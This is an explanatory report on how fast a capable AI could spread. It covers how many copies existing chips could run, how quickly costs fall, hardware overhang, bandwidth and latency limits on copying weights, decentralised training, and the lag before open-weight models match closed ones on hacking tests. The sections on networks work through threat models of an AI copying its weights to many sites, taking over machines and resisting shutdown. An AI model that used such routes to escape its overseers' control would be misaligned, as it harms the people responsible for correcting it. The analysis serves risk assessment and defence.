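A million copies is too many for several reasons, and memory is probably the most important. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which is more than one chip can hold, so it has to be split across a group of chips that pass results back and forth. Copies running on the same group can share the weights, but each also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, which gets long when an agent works on a task for hours. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*,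 reported that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. Keeping that text in memory avoids processing it again but increases demand for memory chips, which were already scarce.

The example also assumes that the machines work as efficiently when running copies as they did in training. They are usually less efficient, because a chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. Serving many copies together reduces this waste but doesn't eliminate it. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) replaced the usual count of operations per second with an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By this measure,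 the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An estimate of the possible number of copies based on raw computing power would have missed nearly half of that growth.

Long reasoning limits how much each copy gets done. At 50 tokens per second, a copy takes about five and a half hours to finish a task that requires writing a million tokens. A million copies would still finish more than four million such tasks a day, but each answer would take hours to arrive.

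Finally, customers are already using the machines. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. A developer that kept its whole cluster for its own copies would have to turn away paying customers and delay training its next model. The developer could choose to accept these losses, and would be most tempted to do so when the new model was unusually capable.

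### How many AI workers the world's chips could support

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips (or equivalents) this memory would supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

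They concluded that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of autumn 2026. Working day and night, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Each agent would work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so these figures imply roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

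These totals are for the whole world and include chips not yet made, some of which may go unused until data centres are ready for them. If one company controlled a tenth of the hardware, it could run between 3 million and 17 million agents on the most capable models. The illustrative figure of one million is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for a large developer, even though the calculation behind it ignored memory.

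Many copies of an AI are clearly useful for work that divides easily, such as searching a million programs for security flaws, and dangerous work can divide easily too. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can do dramatically more than fewer agents can, and may be right about problems that depend on one good idea.

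The developer can therefore run many copies with almost no delay from hardware. Other people have to wait until they can obtain the weights or train a similar model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

How long it takes before others can train a similar model is the subject of a simple mathematical model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on training. The hardware available at the time turns this money into H(i) operations, and the algorithms available at the time turn the operations into performance:

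p = A(H(i))

Over the years, chips provide more computation for the same price, and researchers find ways to train with less computation. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency and derive two effects from its growth. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, so those with the largest budgets keep advancing.

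In an example from Pilz and colleagues, an AI gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such an AI. As compute efficiency improves, a company that spends heavily on training can do it, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has long had more advanced AI, and may have discovered a Capability Y that nobody else has. For a period after the first company develops X, only a few organisations have it. If X is dangerous, Pilz and colleagues regard this as the critical period for preparing regulation or defences.

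The period before a smaller developer reaches X lasts log k ÷ log g years, where k is the leader's budget divided by the smaller developer's, and g is the factor by which the cost of reaching X falls each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, and that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in recognising images had been halving every nine months. Together, these trends make g about 3.6. This agrees fairly well with actual prices, as the cost of training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

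Suppose the leader spends $100 million, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A company with $5 million would reach the same performance after two years and four months, and an individual with $50,000 after six years. These figures assume that budgets stay the same, that everybody benefits equally from better algorithms, and that nobody can use a model somebody else has trained. Pilz and colleagues go on to relax all three assumptions.

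Leaders' training budgets have grown from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. A leader that spends more reaches X sooner, but X then takes longer to become affordable for a small company. Leading companies also disclose less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI published the details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Both changes lengthen the critical period. But if the leader publishes its model's weights, or somebody steals them, the period can end the same day, because the recipients don't have to train anything.

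When an ability has a performance ceiling, the leaders stop pulling ahead and everybody else catches up. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can hardly do better than the student. Ceilings limit one possible defence during the critical period, which is to use the leaders' better models to find and repair weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Near a ceiling, the leaders' models are not much better, although the leaders can still run more copies. In some fields, even a better model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts protein structures well but cannot easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

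They also describe an exception to the rule that dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Specialised biological models like it could be dangerous without ever being expensive. The "few places" premise would then be false for them from the start, and there might be no critical period.

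### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

People who already have a model's weights, or who buy access to it, care about the cost of running it. That cost has fallen much faster than the training costs Pilz and colleagues described. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

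At 13-fold per year, a 10,000-fold reduction takes about 3.6 years (log 10,000 ÷ log 13). Hertling calculated that the same reduction would take twenty years, assuming that computing power doubled every 18 months. If the two figures measured the same thing, an AI that started on 10,000 computers would fit on one in less than a fifth of the time Hertling expected.

Hertling counted machines, while Roodman and Bye counted money, and a price can fall without any change in how many machines a copy needs. A company that is first to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors arrive, and one reader of the article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss to attract customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year and attributed it to a combination of competition, better hardware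 and better algorithms. Estimates also vary with the test. The study cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and 3.2-fold on another.

In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and hardware from the price of inference. They estimate that efficiency then improves three- to tenfold a year, and present this as work in progress. This is closer to what Hertling needed, since it estimates how much less computation the same performance takes. At these rates, a 10,000-fold reduction would take between four and a little over eight years without any improvement in hardware.

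| Yearly fall | What falls | Years for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Machines needed, with an 18-month doubling (Hertling) | 20 |
| 3-fold | Computation needed, low estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | Computation needed, high estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.0 |
| 13-fold | Price of a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | 3.6 |

The table assumes that each rate stays constant for years, but the price of a given score falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 66% per quarter when an ability is new (75-fold if sustained for a year), but only 32% per quarter two years later (4.7-fold per year). If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 32%, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years and 10,000-fold in a little more than four. The 10,000-fold reduction would take longer if the rate kept slowing.

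Most of the reduction in the hardware that a small company or a criminal group needs may come in the first year, when officials are still arguing about what the model can do. For someone planning a response, the speed of that early decline probably matters more than its final date. Another reader argued that real projects also involve failed attempts, checking and a person who approves the result, and that the cost of these would fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score. That seems right for a hospital, but an attacker who can tolerate a hundred failures needs less checking. The fall in test prices may therefore be a better guide to misuse than to ordinary business.

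### Whether slowing down makes the problem worse

Some people cite hardware overhang as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. If developers always build the most capable AI that the world's computers can support, the newest AI will need a large share of those computers just to run. No single advance could then put thousands of copies into use, and society would have time to adapt. If researchers slowed down while factories kept making chips, computers would accumulate, and there could be enough of them to run many copies of the next capable AI as soon as it appeared.

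Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales of new capacity have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the total cannot outgrow sales for long. If either rate continued through a two-year pause in training, the world would have between six and eleven times as much computing power when the pause ended.

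*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against building superhuman AI. Its online supplement replies to the argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. One reply is that intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand much faster AIs could soon follow. The supplement supports this by comparing a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human, who uses as much as a large light bulb.

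That comparison is misleading, because a data centre can run many copies of an AI at once. If the illustrative cluster used as much power per chip as New Carlisle, it would draw about 450 megawatts, or roughly 400 watts for each of its 1.2 million copies. A person uses about 100 watts. Real copies need more power than the example assumes, but the gap is still much smaller than that between a city and a light bulb. There may be far more room to improve the efficiency of training, which would use over a terawatt-hour of electricity in the cluster's hundred days.

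The machines used to train an AI become available to run it as soon as training finishes, however fast the developer got there. Racing ahead can keep the world's computers busy with training, but the owner of the largest cluster could still run a million copies the day after training ends.

The supplement also questions whether moving quickly gains useful time. It says that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that a rapid succession of more capable AIs would not teach people how. It also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a fair criticism of Altman, since he added to the stock of hardware that the argument treats as the danger, but it does not refute the argument.

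Even so, a pause that covered only training would probably leave more computers available to run the next capable AI. Whether that matters depends on how people use the pause. If a million copies can already appear before anyone outside responds, raising that number to ten million would not reduce the time for a response, although it could increase the damage. Two years of preparation, however, could make the response considerably faster. Governments could also prevent the build-up of computers by including chips and data centres in the pause.

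An overhang could appear without any pause. The 2018 essay that rejected the idea assumed developers would use all the hardware they could get. Li and Bye calculated that the hardware they projected would imply revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. On recent trends, the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If demand doesn't grow fast enough to close that gap, many machines will be mostly idle, and a new AI could use them without displacing other users.

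### What still limits the number of copies

Hardware remains a serious obstacle to anyone outside the leading companies who wants to train a frontier model or run millions of copies. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because it is physical. A large data centre is hard to hide because it contains thousands of specialised chips and uses a great deal of power. Sellers can also refuse to supply chips, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Some steps in making the chips depend on only a few companies, and a rival cannot quickly bypass them because the supply chain is complex and slow to expand.

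Arranging enough power for AI hardware takes years. Epoch AI found that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If this continues, the largest one in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, and will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Memory is the more immediate limit, since Li and Bye's estimate assumes that its supply determines how many AI chips the industry can make. An AI trying to spread quickly would have to wait for memory and power like any other user, unless it took over machines that already had both.

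AI hardware is also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

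Some chips get past export controls, however. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100, buildings included, $3 billion would pay for about 60,000 H100s. That many chips would take sixteen months to complete the illustrative training run, and by then the leading developers would have newer models. But if the chips' owner obtained the finished weights, the same chips could run about 240,000 copies by the simple calculation. Memory limits would reduce that number but leave a useful fraction of it.

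Running one copy of a model takes very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Once the weights of such a model are on the internet, chip shortages and export licence requirements are unlikely to stop somebody from running it on a home computer.

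## How far do networks limit the spread of an AI?

Networks could slow an AI's spread at three points. Copying the weights to a new place depends mostly on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. Running one copy across distant machines depends more on latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, because the machines have to wait for one another at every token. Low bandwidth and high latency can both slow training across distant machines.

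In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed bandwidth and the speed of light among the things that might limit how fast AI could improve itself. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, replied that nothing on the list was likely to be a significant bottleneck. When an AI spreads, bandwidth and the speed of light barely limit copying it, but they limit running it much more, and they limit training more each year.

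### "Everywhere moments later"

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s, wrote that a superhuman machine connected to the internet would be "everywhere moments later". Alexander Kruel called this an extreme view in a LessWrong discussion of an expert survey on AI progress. He asked why the first such AI would not need a state-of-the-art supercomputer. His example of a large computing job was rendering the film *Avatar*, which used machines with 35,000 processor cores, 104 terabytes of working memory and three petabytes (3,000 terabytes) of storage. Kruel added that copying itself would be much harder for an AI if its memories grew as fast as the data from a particle physics laboratory.

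The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that an AI could hardly copy itself over the existing internet within seconds, but that a few minutes was more reasonable and the difference did not matter for safety. Gwern also thought ordinary computers had enough capacity. A cheap desktop of the time had two cores, four gigabytes of memory and 500 gigabytes of storage, so 26,000 of them would match the film studio's memory, and fewer would match its cores and storage. Gwern doubled the number to 52,000 because an AI might not be able to use all of each machine. The AI could also move in stages, first sending a small "seed" that would later grow into something close to the original.

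Gwern was right that a delay of minutes is no safer than one of seconds. Repairing software or passing a law takes months, so even a day's delay helps only people who already have a response ready. The comparison with film rendering is weaker, because a language model is harder to divide into pieces that computers can work on separately. Gwern noted that rendering divides this way, and suggested that slow connections might therefore matter less than they seemed to.

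### How long the weights take to copy

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Connection speed | 30 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 3 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second | 67 minutes | 37 hours | 13 years |
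| 100 megabits per second | 40 minutes | 22 hours | 7.6 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9 months |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.4 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.8 days |

The slowest speed in the table is a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Thirty gigabytes is about what a top consumer graphics card can hold.

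The table shows why Kruel and Gwern could disagree so widely. If the first very capable AI needed petabytes, as Kruel thought possible, copying it could take most of a year even at a gigabit per second. But language models have turned out to be much smaller. The largest for which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* found training details is Llama 4 Behemoth. Its two trillion weights would take up two to four terabytes, depending on how precisely they are stored. Gwern's figure of a few minutes is right for a small model on a good connection, or for a large one on the connections that data centres use.

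The seed would make the first transfer quicker, but today a model's ability is mostly in its weights, so a seed of a few gigabytes would have to be a weaker model. It would still need to download the full model and find machines that could run it.

Sending an AI's weights to many sites need not take much longer than sending them to one. A single source that sent a terabyte of weights to 1,000 sites in turn, at a gigabit per second, would need about three months. But if every site that has the weights passes them on, the number of sites doubles every 2.2 hours, and 1,000 sites have them after ten doublings, or 22 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the same process takes a little over nine days. File-sharing systems are faster because each recipient passes on pieces of a file before it has the whole.

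A data centre's owner could slow the first copy by limiting outgoing traffic. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to leave. But a company that sells access to its model has to let text out. A million copies each writing 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, produce about 200 megabytes of text per second. A limit high enough for this text would also let a terabyte out in less than an hour and a half. A strict limit is therefore more practical for a model that only a few employees use than for one with millions of customers.

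### Running one copy across distant machines

Dividing a model among distant machines usually means splitting it by layers, the successive stages of calculation that turn a text into the next token. Each machine holds some of the layers, runs them and sends the intermediate results to the next machine. The last machine produces a token, which has to return to the first machine before work on the following token can begin.

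Inside a data centre these trips take very little time. Over the internet, ten hops of 50 milliseconds each add half a second to every token, so a single stream of text cannot exceed two tokens per second, however fast the chips are. At that speed, the million-token task that took five and a half hours in the earlier example takes nearly six days. Greater bandwidth does not remove this delay, because the signal still has to travel the distance. Epoch AI notes that light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres.

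The less memory each machine has, the more hops each token needs. A one-terabyte model fits on ten machines if each has 100 gigabytes of suitable memory. On graphics cards with 32 gigabytes, the same model needs 32 machines, and each token takes 1.6 seconds. If the model could use half the memory of each of Gwern's desktops, one copy would need 500 desktops and would write one token every 25 seconds, even if the desktops calculated instantly. All 52,000 desktops could hold about a hundred copies, and each copy would need more than nine months for the million-token task.

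Latency limits the speed of each stream more than it limits the total amount of work, because a chain of machines can process many texts at once. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, divided a model with 30 billion weights among three graphics cards and gave it 32 texts at a time. Communication between machines took 17.8% of the time when the cards were in one data centre and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The reported timings imply that each step took about 1.8 times as long across the three states as in the data centre, a tolerable slowdown for three machines and a model about a thirtieth the size of the trillion-weight example.

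Chen and colleagues then built a system, BloomBee, that reduces the penalty. It puts more layers on each machine to cut the number of hops, compresses the intermediate results, and sends one group of results while the machine calculates the next. It also uses a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which requires fewer trips. Over the internet, sending all the guesses took longer than the trips it saved, so BloomBee discards the least promising ones before sending the rest. BloomBee processed up to 1.76 times as much text as earlier systems for scattered machines, but Chen and colleagues still intend it for work that nobody is waiting for, such as going through large sets of documents.

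Running a model across distant machines can sometimes work better for people with very little hardware. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which distant servers, each with only a few gigabytes of graphics memory, ran large models much faster than a single machine that had to keep moving the weights in and out of its graphics card. But better planning tends to favor fewer machines that are closer together. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that each additional machine in a chain added significantly more communication time than it saved in calculation. Their system for volunteers' graphics cards therefore keeps each copy of a model within one region and on as few machines as possible.

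An AI that had to run on home computers could still do slow work that divides into many separate tasks. It would struggle with anything that required a long chain of reasoning in a short time, such as responding to people trying to shut it down.

### Training across distant machines

Training matters for early detection because a single enormous data centre is easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train without one. A large company can divide a training run among several of its own data centres, or many volunteers can train a model together over the internet without central control.

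In the usual training method, each group of machines computes adjustments to the weights from a batch of text, and the groups then combine them before starting the next batch. For a model with 671 billion weights, a single exchange over home connections would take about eight days, and Epoch AI calculates that the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

A company can solve this problem with better cables. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. Epoch AI designed a much larger hypothetical run, with 10 gigawatts of power spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. It would take at most 5% longer than a run in one place. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but fibre is cheap compared with chips, so the network would add less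 than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, since these are simpler to run.

Volunteers don't have such cables, so they have to communicate less. They usually do this with DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different text for many steps, without contacting the others. It then sends only the overall change in its weights. The system averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared weights and sends them back for another round. If the sites communicate once every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send a five-hundredth as much data, and performance fell only slightly in the original experiments.

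In a newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the sites don't wait for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reported that Google had used this version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the bandwidth required fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In tests with real models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

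Training also continued when a whole site failed, and the site rejoined when it came back. To stop this kind of training run by taking an axe to servers, the option Carrier offered as reassurance, people would need to reach most of the sites or the central program. A single owner could still stop the whole run with one instruction.

Covenant-72B was the largest model that volunteers had trained over the internet by March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave, with up to 20 participants contributing to the shared weights at a time. The machines calculated for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes that the system had compressed more than 146-fold. They were calculating 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier project with a model a seventh the size.

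The finished model has 72 billion weights and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, called it a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Dividing training among sites also wastes some of the computation. In tests of DiLoCo, going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend to 10,000 sites and estimated a factor of about six, though nobody has tried anything close to that number. That loss is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in computation, so a shortage of machines limits volunteers more than the training method does.

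The gap between training over the internet and frontier training could still close. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, volunteers would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubted that they could find enough computers to do so this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 4% of the estimate for Grok 4.

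Some newer kinds of training depend less on the network. In one kind, a model attempts many problems, and a program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights. Distant machines can produce the attempts separately, using weights that are a few updates old, and send back only text. Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines. The machines that produced the attempts did four times as much computation as those that adjusted the weights.

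For now, the "few places" premise holds better for owners than for buildings. Officials looking for one gigantic data centre could miss a company that splits a training run among ordinary-looking ones, but they would still have only a handful of companies to question. Volunteer training is harder to regulate, and Epoch AI expects it to produce models that are behind the frontier, but not far behind.

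### What has to be at the far end

Copying a terabyte to a thousand sites in a day achieves little if those sites can't run the model. Similarly, Loosemore argued in 2011 that if the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds more with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

Covenant-72B gives a rough idea of how many suitable machines people will offer to a stranger's project. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for a complete copy of a trillion-weight model. The project rewarded contributors through a blockchain, and Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24 active participants at a time. That is a small sample from one online community, and commercial data centres have vastly more such machines. But those machines have owners and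 paying customers, so an AI or a thief with a copy of the weights would have to rent or gain control of them.

Bandwidth therefore delays the spread of a large model by hours or days, while a shortage of suitable machines could delay it for much longer. Neither limit causes much delay for a model small enough to run on a home graphics card. An ordinary connection can deliver a model of that size in 40 minutes.

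## How long does it take for others to match a new ability?

Copying a model's weights takes hours or days, so the lag in access depends mostly on when somebody publishes the weights of a model as capable as the frontier model. Researchers estimate this lag by comparing open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of their estimates for 2025 and 2026 are between two and ten months.

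Many people can use a closed model from the day of its release, but only through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. The open-weight lag is therefore the time before outsiders can use an ability without these controls, which matters most for misuse. It does not show how soon organisations will adopt the ability, and it offers no protection from the frontier model itself, since many copies may already be running in its developer's data centres.

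Researchers usually measure the lag from the closed model's public release, not from the day the ability first existed. If the people able to act learn of the ability at release, the measured lag equals the time they have to respond, because any earlier months of secrecy lengthen the spread lag and the detection delay equally. That time is two months shorter if they learn of the ability two months after release.

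### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. For each level on the scale, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open-weight one. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3, but individual gaps varied far more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

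Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This rule was generous to open models, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap rose to six months. The four-month figure is more useful to a cautious defender who wants to know when an open model may have caught up, while the six-month figure is a better guide to when it has.

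*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and neither model changed in between. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

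The release-day figure is also the shortest wait for any ability the new model brings. Suppose closed models reach one level in March and a higher one in May, and the next open-weight model passes both in August. The higher level became openly available after three months and the lower one after five. The 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro are therefore close to a best case, and most of the abilities it made openly available had been exclusive to closed models for longer.

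### Hacking ability

Defenders need to know about particular abilities, and the best measurements are for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, examined two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both attempted 70 short tasks that require specific skills such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with AISI's usual token limit. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates.

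GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests.

AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than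 the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Attackers may therefore get an ability later, but at a price that lets them try it on far more targets.

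Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success is too few to estimate the success rate reliably. If the true rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though some of the failures would probably set off alarms in a defended network.

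Kimi K3 was much further behind on the hardest part of a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It could not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models on the hacking-only version of its index. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put it six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can manage doubles every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

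| Study | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
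| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, on one day | 93 days |

The water plants in the earlier example needed eight months to replace their software. Every lag in this table is shorter than that, so the open-weight model would have arrived before they finished, even if testers had found the ability on the first day.

A model that is six months behind can also do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

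### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and estimates of its lag range from two to eight months. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own test results put it level with models about two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as acknowledging a lag of three to six months. AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven on the network attack. CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw any results, found a lag of eight months.

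Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, both too close to the maximum to show much difference. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

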